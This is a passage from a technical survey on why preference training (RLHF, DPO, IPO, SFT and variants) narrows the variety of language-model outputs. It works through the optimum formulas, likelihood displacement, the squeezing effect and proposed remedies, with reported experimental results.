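The calculation assumes that the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters' choices, which it always can with two responses but not always with more. It also assumes that the reference model gives both answers equally often, although this matters little at β = 0.1. If the reference model gave the favourite only 1% of the time, the optimum would still give it 99.99% of the time. Finally, the calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum. Early stopping kept the model far from its optimum in the earlier example of a 200-token response, but it does less to prevent narrowing here, because a model that drops one of two equally likely answers is only 0.69 nats from its reference. An ordinary RLHF run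 can easily move that far.

With more than two answers, p becomes the share of people who rank an answer first. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which four policies get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10%. If β = 0.1 and the reference model gives the four policies equal probability, the optimally trained model gives the first policy as its answer more than 99.99% of the time.

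Whether that is a fault depends on why the raters disagree. If the 20% in an 80/20 split hold different values, the optimum almost eliminates their view. If they misread the question, it removes their mistakes, much as a majority vote would. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagreed 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and that much of this disagreement may be random noise.

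They also apply the argument to wording, writing that even when people have no strong preference between two synonyms, the optimum would use one of them nearly all the time. This claim is too strong for β = 0.1. If people are evenly split, the reference model's ratio between the synonyms doesn't change. When the reference model uses both equally, a 51% preference for one raises its share to only 60%. Making one synonym disappear takes a clearer preference or a smaller β.

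### Separating entropy from the pull of the reference

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of variety, even though the optimum would be narrower still without it. They object that a single coefficient, β, weights both terms of this reverse KL: the model's own entropy H(π) and the cross-entropy H(π, π_ref), which is low when responses are probable under the reference model.

KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

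A developer who lowers β to give the reward more influence also weakens the incentive to keep responses varied.

Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), gives the entropy a separate weight, written η here:

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] + η · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/η) · exp(r(y)/η)

Setting η equal to β gives ordinary RLHF. With η = 1, the 80/20 split stays 80/20 if the reference model is neutral. In general, the SPL optimum is the ordinary RLHF optimum sampled at temperature η/β, with the temperature applied to whole responses rather than single tokens. Changing the temperature therefore doesn't change which response is most probable.

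Proportional representation also makes bad texts more likely. With η = 1 and β = 0.1, the reference probabilities enter the optimum only as their tenth root. If one text is e¹⁰⁰ times less likely than another under the reference model, that ratio shrinks to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Bad texts vastly outnumber good ones, so weakening the reference this much raises their total probability. Slocum and colleagues indeed got their best results at intermediate values of η. Some of their example stories use η = 2β, and at that setting the optimum for an 80/20 split still gives the favourite 99.9% of the time.

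They tested SPL by changing the loss used in DPO. In the first experiment, they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF and sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They plotted each of three measures of variety against each of three measures of quality. SPL offered a better trade-off than DPO with a raised token temperature in all nine plots, and in six it also beat DPO with sampling rules that exclude improbable tokens.

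Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium-difficulty mathematics problems. On the hardest school problems, SPL solved 10% more than ordinary DPO with 128 attempts each, and 4% more than DPO at a higher temperature. SPL also improved calibration on two multiple-choice tests, with similar accuracy. The experiments show that more entropy at the level of whole responses is useful, but they don't show that a model reproduces the split among its raters.

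### A preference for familiar text

Amplified majorities can narrow a model even if raters judge only the merits of each response. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters also favour text that is familiar and easy to process, which they call typicality bias. They measure typicality by the log probability of a response under a base model and write the reward as

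r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

where r_true is the response's real merit and α is the strength of the bias. (They include a noise term too, but it is the same for every response to a prompt and cancels.) The RLHF optimum then becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

Without the bias, responses of equal merit keep their relative probabilities from the reference model. The bias makes the optimum raise those probabilities to a power above 1, which is sharpening in the strict sense. If α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the power is 6.7, and a response that was twice as likely as an equally good one becomes about 104 times as likely. MARA, a method from GX-Chen and colleagues, has the opposite effect because it raises the reward of rarer good responses.

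Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored correctness and overall helpfulness separately. Among 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, they tested whether the more probable response tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimate was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A response's chance of getting the higher helpfulness score rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in log probability between it and the other response went from one standard deviation below average to one above.

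The association is clear, but two equally correct answers can differ in quality. A well-organised answer may be both more probable and more helpful than a muddled one with the same facts, and some of that advantage would show up as bias in the regression.

The estimate also doesn't match the formula, because the regression uses the average log probability per token and the formula uses the log probability of the whole response. If the bias depends on the average, the power for responses of N tokens is 1 + α/(βN). With α = 0.57, β = 0.1 and 100 tokens, it is about 1.06 instead of 6.7. At β = 0.01 it would be 1.57. The measured bias could therefore strongly affect one-word answers but only mildly affect long ones.

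A wider check tested five base models on 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets. The models gave the preferred response the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. This is weaker evidence about human taste because the comparison doesn't control for correctness and GPT-4 labeled one of the datasets.

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training, called "verbalized sampling". Users ask for several responses, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. The idea is that even a collapsed model, which always gives its most probable output, will give a varied list if that is the most probable output for the prompt. Zhang and colleagues compared verbalized sampling with simpler prompts on commercial and open models, drawing 30 responses per topic. The table shows average embedding distance as a percentage.

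| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Most of the gain came from asking for a list. Adding probabilities helped further, and human judges also rated the outputs with probabilities the most varied, though for jokes the difference from a plain list was small (3.01 against 2.93 on a four-point scale). Average quality scores fell by about one to three points out of 100. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that adding probabilities had no general advantage over just asking for all the answers in one list. On simple questions with many answers, adding them raised coverage after 100 answers from 92.4% to 93.8% for Llama 8B but lowered it from 92.8% to 87.2% for GPT-4o.

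The prompt's success is also poor evidence about the cause of narrowing. A model writing a list can see its earlier items and avoid repeating them, so the list doesn't show what the model would produce if it answered the original request several times independently. According to *Verbalized Sampling*, the prompt also increases variety in models that have had SFT but no preference training. A direct test would be to train one model on ordinary preferences and another on preferences corrected for typicality, then compare their outputs.

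### Different standards in one score

A reward model normally gives each response one score, even when its raters want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's income or the instructions she received.

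In their example, students rate a chatbot that advises on university admissions. Most come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of the students lose one unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain twenty. Students gain 3.2 units on average when it is mentioned, but four out of five comparisons favour leaving it out. The reward model learns the 80/20 split, and at β = 0.1 the optimal policy mentions the grant in about one in a million responses.

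Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when raters compare all pairs equally often, the fitted rewards rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. This rule can favour a compromise that nobody likes best. Suppose a chatbot can answer the question "Should the city centre be closed to cars?" with yes, no, a balanced answer or a clumsy version of the balanced answer. Half the raters rank these yes, balanced, clumsy, no, and the other half rank them no, balanced, clumsy, yes. The balanced answer gets the highest Borda count.

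The balanced answer ties with "yes" and with "no", but every rater prefers it to the clumsy one. It therefore wins two-thirds of its comparisons on average, while "yes" and "no" each win half. A fitted Bradley–Terry model gives it a reward about 0.53 higher than theirs. If the reference model gives all four answers equally often, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 produces the balanced answer about 99% of the time, although no rater ranked it first.

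*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) makes a related formal argument that a single reward cannot align a model with diverse preferences, and that training on a single reward favours the majority group over the minority. How completely the minority's answer disappears still depends on β, as the 80/20 example shows.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested for hidden context in HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They gave reward models pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful response in 3.7% of pairs, one trained only on helpfulness in 52.4%, and one trained on both in 25.1%. They then trained reward models to output a range of possible scores for each response. The ranges reflected the conflict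 between the two standards, and judging responses by the low end of the range reduced the 25.1% to 13.4% in the better version. The results show that mixing standards changes what a reward model favours, but they did not measure the variety of a chatbot's answers.

### Whether more or better data would help

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind corrects only majorities that arise by chance. If ten raters judge two answers that the population likes equally, there is about a one in three chance that at least seven will choose the same one. A model fitted exactly to a 7–3 split at β = 0.1 would give the favourite 99.98% of the two answers' combined probability. With thousands of raters, the split would be close to even and this effect would vanish.

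If people really split 80/20, asking more of them won't change the split. More data would also make the estimate of α more precise without making α smaller. Skobelev and colleagues point out that such effects belong to the population objective, so they remain even when a model fits unlimited data perfectly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the stronger result that, with hidden context, no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even from an unlimited number. This is because a comparison records which response a rater prefers but not by how much.

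More careful labelling can make the target narrower. Suppose 63% of raters prefer the better of two answers and most of the rest have made mistakes. Clearer instructions might raise the share to 90%, which at β = 0.1 would increase the odds in favour of the better answer from about 200 to one to about 3.5 billion to one. This is an improvement if the other answer is wrong, but a loss if it is only slightly worse.

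A developer who wants to keep legitimate disagreement needs different information. Ratings of how much each answer helps would show the strong needs of a minority, as in the Pell Grant example. Recording who made each judgement, and by what standard, would let the developer train separate rewards for different groups. If the chatbot were then told which group a user belongs to, it could give different groups different answers, though it might still give each user the same answer every time.

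## Direct preference optimisation and other offline preference methods

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the same comparisons as an RLHF reward model and, in theory, has the same optimum as RLHF. Any narrowing that follows from the preferences and β should therefore appear in both. But DPO never samples from the model during training, and its loss constrains very few of the model's probabilities, so a trained model can end up far from the shared optimum.

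### From the RLHF optimum to a loss on pairs

Solving the formula for the RLHF optimum for the reward gives

r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z

Z cancels when the Bradley–Terry model compares two responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO in 2023, could therefore put the model being trained, π, in place of π* and fit it to the raters' choices directly. If y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one, the loss depends on a single number, the margin:

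m = log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)]

DPO loss = −log σ(β·m), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t))

Training starts with π equal to π_ref, so the margin is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the margin grows.

For the 80/20 split discussed earlier, the average loss is lowest when σ(βm) = 0.8. At β = 0.1, the margin m is then 13.9 nats, which is the same millionfold increase in the odds as at the RLHF optimum.

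DPO's loss is ordinary maximum likelihood on the raters' choices, which amounts to a forward KL between those choices and the model's predictions of them. People often call DPO mode-seeking because of its reverse KL penalty. That penalty shapes the optimal policy, but unlike RLHF, DPO doesn't minimise a reverse KL to that policy. If DPO drops modes, the cause must be a peaked optimal policy or the way training approaches it.

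According to *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, finding the shared optimum in practice would require full data coverage and infinite computation. Ordinary DPO falls far short of both conditions.

### When every pair goes one way

A typical preference dataset contains each pair once, with one label. The loss is therefore the same as if every rater had chosen y⁺, and no finite margin minimises it. At β = 0.1, the loss is 0.31 at a margin of 10 nats, 0.007 at 50 and 0.00005 at 100. It never reaches zero, so longer training can always lower it further by making the rejected response less probable.

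In this situation β stops working as a penalty. The loss is lowest when the rejected response has zero probability, whatever β is, and a larger β only makes the loss flatten out sooner. A separate reward model is trained on the same kind of loss, which likewise favours an ever larger gap between the scores of the two responses. But the scores are fixed and finite once that training stops, and the KL penalty then applies to everything the policy samples.

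Azar and colleagues (2024) analysed this weakness in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* and proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one:

IPO loss = (m − 1/(2β))²

If one response in a pair always wins, IPO's best margin is 1/(2β), or 5 nats at β = 0.1, which multiplies that response's odds by about 148. For an 80/20 split at the same β, the best margin is 3 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 20, compared with about a million under DPO. At β = 0.01, the same split gives 30 nats and multiplies the odds by more than ten trillion. IPO keeps the margin finite, but the developer still has to choose a β large enough to keep it small.

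### What the loss leaves open

Both losses depend only on the difference between two log probabilities. Suppose a model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.30 and the rejected one 0.20. Training could move them to 0.45 and 0.003, or to 0.03 and 0.0002. The ratio is 150 to one either way, so the DPO loss is identical. But in the second case, the total probability of responses that appear in no pair rises from 50% to 97%.

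If raters compared every possible response to a prompt with every other, their comparisons would determine the whole distribution, but a single pair determines only the difference between its two responses.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the preferred responses become less probable on average even though the loss falls. They reproduced it in a very simple setting, where each prompt contained a statement and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred token, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

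| Model | Preferred / rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and "No" after a space |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other spellings of "sure" |

In the first row, the most probable string has almost vanished, but the model still answers yes. In the second, training meant to make the model say "No" made it more likely to say "Yes". Razin and colleagues found similar results with IPO, which makes sense because capping the margin doesn't determine the absolute probabilities.

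Their explanation concerns the model's last layer. The model stores a vector for every token and multiplies it with a vector for the current context to get the token's logit, a raw score that it then converts into a probability. Imagine that these vectors are single numbers, with "Never" at −1.5, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. To raise "No" relative to "Never", training increases the context's number, because "No" has the higher number of the two. An increase of 1 lowers the logit of "Never" by 1.5 and that of "No" by 1, so the margin grows as intended, but it also raises the logit of "Yes" by 1. The update depends on the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never", so what they have in common cancels out, and in this example the difference points towards "Yes".

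For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's internal vectors. They sum the vectors along each response, take the inner product of the two sums and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. The higher the score, the more probability the preferred response tends to lose. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, this effect lowered its refusal rate on a safety benchmark from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high scores prevented the drop and worked better than adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses.

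Displacement departs from the RLHF optimum, but it isn't the same as narrowing. A model that stops refusing, for example, has moved towards responses it used to give less often, whereas sharpening would make its most common responses even more common.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found that lowering the probability of an already improbable output concentrates probability.

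A training step against output i changes the logits as follows, where η is the step size and p the current probabilities:

logit of i: falls by η(1 − pᵢ)

logit of every other output j: rises by η·pⱼ

The outputs that were already most probable get the largest boost. Suppose a model gives four outputs probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and training lowers the probability of the last one in steps of size 1.

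| | Favourite | Second | Third | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| After one step | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| After three steps | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | below 0.001 |

The second and third outputs have lost most of their probability, even though nobody rated them. Removing the penalised output and rescaling the others would have given probabilities of about 0.71, 0.20 and 0.09. The RLHF target would also have these probabilities if the last output had a very low reward and the other three had equal rewards. The squeezing effect therefore makes the model's distribution sharper than the target.

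A step against the most probable response has the opposite effect. The four probabilities become about 0.60, 0.28, 0.11 and 0.01, a flatter distribution than before. Whether a negative update narrows a model's distribution therefore depends on how probable the rejected response was.

DPO also takes a positive step on the preferred response, which can cancel the squeezing effect. When both responses are single tokens after the same prompt, the two steps have exactly opposite effects on the logits of all other tokens. If the model could adjust each logit separately, only the two in the pair would change. Squeezing therefore can't explain the "No" and "Never" result, which needs the explanation from shared vectors. Longer responses diverge after a few words, and from then on the positive and negative steps apply to different contexts and may not cancel.

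Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, treat squeezing and likelihood displacement as one phenomenon, but their experiments are useful for understanding squeezing. They first trained a small classifier to choose class 0 out of three classes, then trained it only to make class 1 less likely. Class 2 also lost probability, although the second stage did not target it, and class 0 gained probability.

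They also tracked the probabilities of the chosen response, the rejected response and the model's most confident response in real DPO runs of GPT-2 on question answering and Pythia-2.8B on summarisation. Their remedy computes each update at slightly shifted weights, which reduces movement in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. It raised the probability of the chosen responses, slowed the decline for the rejected ones and prevented a rise for the most confident ones. This supports the proposed mechanism in language models, but both models are small by current standards, and the experiments tracked only three responses per prompt rather than the diversity of the model's outputs.

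*MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how far the absolute probabilities can fall. The prompt asks how long a printer needs for 200 pages at 17 pages a minute. Both responses explain the division and answer 12, and a reward model scored them 0.95 and 0.91.

| | log p(preferred) | log p(rejected) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −14.3 | −43.4 | 29.1 |
| After DPO | −121.5 | −443.2 | 321.7 |
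| After MaPPO | −10.4 | −321.1 | 310.7 |

DPO made the preferred answer less probable by a factor of more than 10⁴⁶. If the two scores were the rewards in an RLHF objective with β = 0.1, the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities should have grown by 0.4 nats, but it grew by almost 293. At this β, the pair's own gradient would have become negligible long before the gap grew that large, so updates on other pairs probably caused much of the change.

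MaPPO multiplies the rejected response's term in the loss by the difference in reward, so near-ties have less effect. On one pair of correct answers, it kept the preferred answer probable but still made the rejected one vastly less probable. This single pair was selected to illustrate a rival method and doesn't show how common such extreme changes are.

Rejected responses that the model would almost never write are particularly hazardous. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, attributes squeezing to these "easy negatives". DPO multiplies each pair's gradient by 1 − σ(βm), which shrinks as the margin m grows. But the margin measures change from the reference model, so this factor starts at one half even if the rejected response was already extremely improbable. At β = 0.1, the factor doesn't fall below 1% until the margin reaches 46 nats.

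*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* concludes that squeezing comes from an unregulated gradient on the rejected response and isn't an inherent flaw of preference optimisation. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, likewise blames "improperly applied gradient ascent". If they are right, developers can reduce the narrowing by choosing different preference pairs or weighting them differently, without changing the target.

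### On-policy samples and negative gradients

Moving probability quickly onto good responses is the purpose of training, so squeezing is not purely a defect. Tajwar and colleagues sort preference methods by whether training samples new responses from the current model ("on-policy" sampling) and whether it explicitly lowers the probability of some responses (a "negative gradient").

| Method | On-policy samples | Negative gradient |
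|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | yes |
| DPO, IPO | no | yes |
| Repeated fine-tuning on the model's own best samples | yes | no |
| Supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses | no | no |

They argue that either property can make a method mode-seeking, meaning that it quickly concentrates probability on a subset of the high-reward responses. Methods with neither property push up the probability of all the high-reward responses at once, which is slower. This is a claim about speed, since all the methods have the same optimum in theory.

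They formalise the argument by comparing forward and reverse KL for a categorical distribution. To see the difference, suppose the model assigns 80% probability to a bad response, 15% to a good response A and 5% to another good response B. The target puts almost nothing on the bad response, 60% on A and 40% on B. The table shows one gradient step of size 1 on the logits.

| | Bad | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
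| Start | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| After a forward KL step | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| After a reverse KL step | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| Target | 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.399 |

The reverse KL step removes much more probability from the bad response, and nearly all of the extra probability goes to A, the good response that the model already favoured. A started out three times as likely as B and is now 5.5 times as likely, although the target ratio is only 1.5. A developer who stops early therefore gets a better but more lopsided model with reverse KL, much as in the narrow phase of Go and colleagues' GPT-2 runs.

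Tajwar and colleagues (2024) compared fine-tuning methods on toy problems, synthetic language tasks and two preference datasets. Methods with on-policy sampling or a negative gradient generally beat those with neither, and the two properties complemented each other. They mattered most when the reference model gave the best responses low probability. When it already favoured good responses, supervised training did well without them. These results explain why developers accept mode-seeking behaviour, but the experiments measured performance, not how much variety that behaviour removes.

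The two properties may also affect variety differently. Responses sampled from the current model are mostly probable under that model, and lowering the probability of such a response spreads probability out. Stored pairs often contain rejected responses that the model would rarely produce, and training against those causes squeezing. This could be why iterative DPO preserved more variety than ordinary DPO in Yang and colleagues' comparison.

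### Replacing the reverse KL penalty

If the reverse KL penalty were responsible for narrowing, a different penalty should help. An early test of this for DPO is by Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*. They showed that for many divergences, each defined by a function f, the RLHF optimum can still be solved for the reward without computing Z:

r(y) = β · f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + constant

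With reverse KL, f′ is a logarithm plus a constant, which gives ordinary DPO. With forward KL, f′ is −π_ref(y)/π(y). Wang and colleagues call the general method f-DPO.

They trained Pythia 2.8B on the HH-RLHF preferences and sampled 25 responses to each test prompt at temperature 1. Self-BLEU measures how much each response overlaps with the others, so lower values mean more variety. The α-divergence lies between the forward and reverse KL divergences.

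| Penalty | Accuracy on preferences | Self-BLEU | Distinct two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8% | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 0.834 | 0.210 |

Variety rises steadily down the table, and accuracy falls. If accuracy is the share of pairs that the model ranks as people did, guessing would score 50%, so the forward KL model had learned little about the preferences. It may have stayed varied mainly because training hadn't changed it much. The Jensen–Shannon result is more interesting because it shows more variety at nearly the same accuracy, but the difference is small.

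The forward KL version does not remove the cause of displacement either. Its margin is β times the difference between π_ref(y⁻)/π(y⁻) and π_ref(y⁺)/π(y⁺). Once that difference is positive, halving the probabilities of both responses doubles it, so the loss falls as probability moves from these two responses to others.

Wang and colleagues also compared f-DPO with PPO on a film review task with GPT-2-large, plotting reward against distance from the reference model. DPO achieved more reward than PPO at the same distance, even though PPO trained on the true reward. Few other comparisons control for distance, and this one gives no sign that DPO has to move a model further than RLHF to achieve the same reward. Within f-DPO, reverse KL again produced the lowest entropy and forward KL the highest. These are older results from small models, and later work needs to confirm that the ranking holds for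 current ones.

### Making DPO more mode-seeking on purpose

Omura and colleagues went in the other direction and built their weakened entropy term into DPO. In the resulting method, H-DPO, the only change to the loss is the coefficient on the trained model:

H-DPO loss = −log σ(αβ · log[π(y⁺)/π(y⁻)] − β · log[π_ref(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁻)])

With α below 1, the model needs a larger gap between the two responses to reach the same loss. Soft Preference Learning changes the same coefficient in the opposite direction to keep more variety.

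In 2024, Omura and colleagues applied H-DPO to a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, using three random seeds for each setting. The scores below are for school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval), with the paper's standard deviations. Entropy and self-BLEU are at temperature 1.

| α | GSM8K | HumanEval | Entropy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | – | – | 1.72 | 0.252 |
| 1 (DPO) | 26.4 ± 1.8 | 28.8 ± 0.5 | 1.32 | 0.326 |
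| 0.95 | 27.8 ± 1.4 | 30.7 ± 0.4 | 1.22 | 0.339 |
| 0.9 | 28.8 ± 2.3 | 29.6 ± 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.364 |
| 0.8 | 28.7 ± 1.2 | 27.8 ± 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.391 |

Slightly decreasing α improved the scores, although the mathematics gain is about as large as the variation between seeds. Variety fell as α decreased. The objective therefore clearly affects entropy when everything else stays the same, and developers can adjust it to raise or lower entropy.

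The paper also claims that H-DPO can give more diverse outputs than DPO, but this is true only if the sampling temperature changes too. On a multiple-choice benchmark, models with a low α kept their accuracy better as the temperature rose, so at equal accuracy they could be sampled at a higher temperature and produce outputs with more entropy. With repeated sampling, a low α gave better coverage of the mathematics problems, but on programming problems α = 1.1 did best after more than 100 attempts. Omura and colleagues suggest that variety helps more in programming because the problems have many valid solutions.

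### When several answers are right

*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies agents, which are models that act over many steps. It trains Qwen3-1.7B to follow instructions in a grid world, solve puzzles with changeable rules and shop on a simulated website. Its coverage score is the number of different successful strategies divided by the number of attempts, so the score increases with both success and variety.

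| Model | Success rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| SFT reference | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| DPO | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| DPO at temperature 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Their method (DDO) | 0.76 | 0.40 |

DPO succeeded slightly more often than its reference model, but in fewer different ways. A second coverage score, which also falls when successes are concentrated in one strategy, dropped from 0.31 to 0.26. But when Ko and colleagues trained one model on all the grid-world tasks together, DPO raised coverage from 0.41 to 0.43.

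The main comparison used a temperature of 0.6. Ko and colleagues say that raising it recovers coverage at the expense of success, but in their results, raising it to 1.5 lowered DPO's success by only one percentage point and brought its coverage above the reference model's coverage at 0.6. Much of the narrowing in these tasks therefore resembled the effect of a lower temperature, unlike the collapse that Janus described in text-davinci-002. Ko and colleagues did not test the reference model at higher temperatures, where its coverage might also have risen.

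Their own method, direct diversity optimisation (DDO), addresses this gap in the DPO loss. If a dataset pairs successes only with failures, the loss contains no term for the ratio between the probabilities of two successes, and training can concentrate probability on one of them. DDO adds pairs of successful actions from the same situation, with a target ratio for each pair. To set the targets, it raises the reference model's probabilities for the successful actions to the power 0.5 and rescales them, which brings them closer to equal.

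All the trained models in the table used the same collected actions, so the gain over DPO comes from the objective. Among the other attempted fixes, selecting pairs for diversity changed average success and coverage by at most 0.02, and two versions of DPO that allow ties lowered success without improving coverage. But at its higher temperature, DPO's coverage differs from DDO's by only 0.01, so DDO's clearest advantage is its success rate.

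### KTO, ORPO and SimPO

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a popular alternative to DPO, uses single responses labelled good or bad instead of pairs. Its loss flattens at both extremes, so a response that is already very probable or very improbable relative to the reference model has little further influence on training. This should limit the effect of bad responses that are easy to suppress, once their probability has fallen far enough. Like DPO, though, KTO sets no target probability for unlabelled responses.

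Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) has no reference model. It adds a term contrasting the preferred and rejected responses to the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred one. The supervised term raises the probability of the preferred response, and Razin and colleagues show formally that such a term helps against displacement, although filtering the data worked better in their refusal experiment. The supervised term also trains the model to imitate the preferred responses, so if those responses are uniform, this term alone can narrow the model's outputs.

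Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) also drops the reference model. It compares the average log probability per token of the preferred and rejected answers, with a required margin between them. As in DPO, increasing the difference between the two always lowers the loss. Because the loss doesn't include π_ref, its target is no longer the RLHF optimum, and no term preserves the reference model's ratio of probabilities between two equally good answers.

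These are predictions from the formulas, and the available measurements hardly test them. Razin and colleagues' IPO result concerns the probabilities of single tokens. Lan and colleagues combined MaPPO with IPO and SimPO but evaluated the models on chat benchmarks, which measure quality, not variety. To rank the methods, researchers would have to train a model with each one from the same SFT model on the same pairs, stop at equal KL divergence or equal quality, and count the different acceptable responses each model produces.

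## Supervised fine-tuning and training on selected samples

According to Tajwar and colleagues, a method can be mode-seeking if it uses on-policy samples or a negative gradient, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on good responses uses neither. Yet SFT accounted for most of the narrowing in one of the pipelines that Yang and colleagues measured. Karouzos and colleagues also found that SFT cut the embedding distance between an OLMo 3 model's creative responses from 0.54 to 0.28.

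### What the SFT loss aims at

Let p be the distribution behind the training data, meaning the responses that the data's authors would write for a prompt if one asked them many times. The average SFT loss of a model π is then

−E_p[log π(y)] = entropy(p) + KL(p‖π)

Training can't change the entropy of the data distribution p, so minimising the cross-entropy loss minimises the forward KL from p to the model. A perfectly fitted model is therefore as varied as its training data. If 30% of the writers of that data would have declined to answer a prompt, the model declines 30% of the time.

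A single update, however, favors the observed token over all others, including good alternatives. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to four tokens when the training text contains the third. A step of size 1 changes their logits by −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1, so every token except the third becomes less probable. Similarly, training on "I like coffee" makes "tea" less probable. Repeating the step forever would give the observed token all the probability, which Li and colleagues consider a flaw in the loss.

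But another example in the data may contain "tea", and that example pushes in the opposite direction. Over the whole dataset, the average change in a token's logit is proportional to p − π, where p is the token's share of the data and π is its current probability. The average change is zero when the model matches the data. So the criticism is right only when the data don't show the alternatives often enough.

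Most instruction datasets have a single response for each prompt, even if the distribution it was drawn from is broad. A model that memorised the dataset would give that response every time. A model's responses stay varied only if it generalises from similar prompts that have different responses, which is why the amount of data and the number of passes over it matter so much.

### How imperfect fitting changes variety

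Skobelev and colleagues work out how a model trained on limited data should differ from its target. They imagine repeating the training many times with fresh data and a fresh random start. For a given context, let b be the difference between the average fitted distribution and p. The expected collision ratio, which is above 1 when the model repeats itself more than the target does, is then

E[R] = 1 + [variance + Σ b(a)² + 2 Σ p(a) · b(a)] / C(p)

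The sums are over tokens a, C(p) is the target's collision probability, and the variance measures how much the fitted probabilities differ between runs.

The first two terms in the brackets can only raise the ratio. Suppose the target gives two answers 50% each, and half the training runs end at 70/30 and half at 30/70. The average is exactly right, so b is zero, but each model has a collision probability of 0.58 instead of 0.50, and the ratio is 1.16. Random fitting error therefore looks like mode collapse even when nothing favours either answer.

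The last term can have either sign. If the target is 80/20 and every run is still at 50/50, the squared differences add 0.18 and the last term subtracts 0.36. The model's collision probability is then 0.50, compared with 0.68 for the target, so its outputs are too varied. The formula applies to any fitting procedure. Unbiased error narrows a model, but biased error can make it more varied, as in this example.

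Skobelev and his colleagues also prove a limit on the size of the error:

|C(p) − C(π)| ≤ √KL(p‖π)

The proof compares pairs of responses because a collision involves two responses. It uses the forward KL, which is the amount by which the average loss exceeds its lowest possible value. Drawing two responses independently doubles the KL, and a standard inequality then limits how much the probability of any event can differ between the model and the target. For example, if the KL for a single response is 0.01 nats and the target's collision probability is 0.38, the model's must be between 0.28 and 0.48. The same limit applies to the average of any similarity score between 0 and 1.

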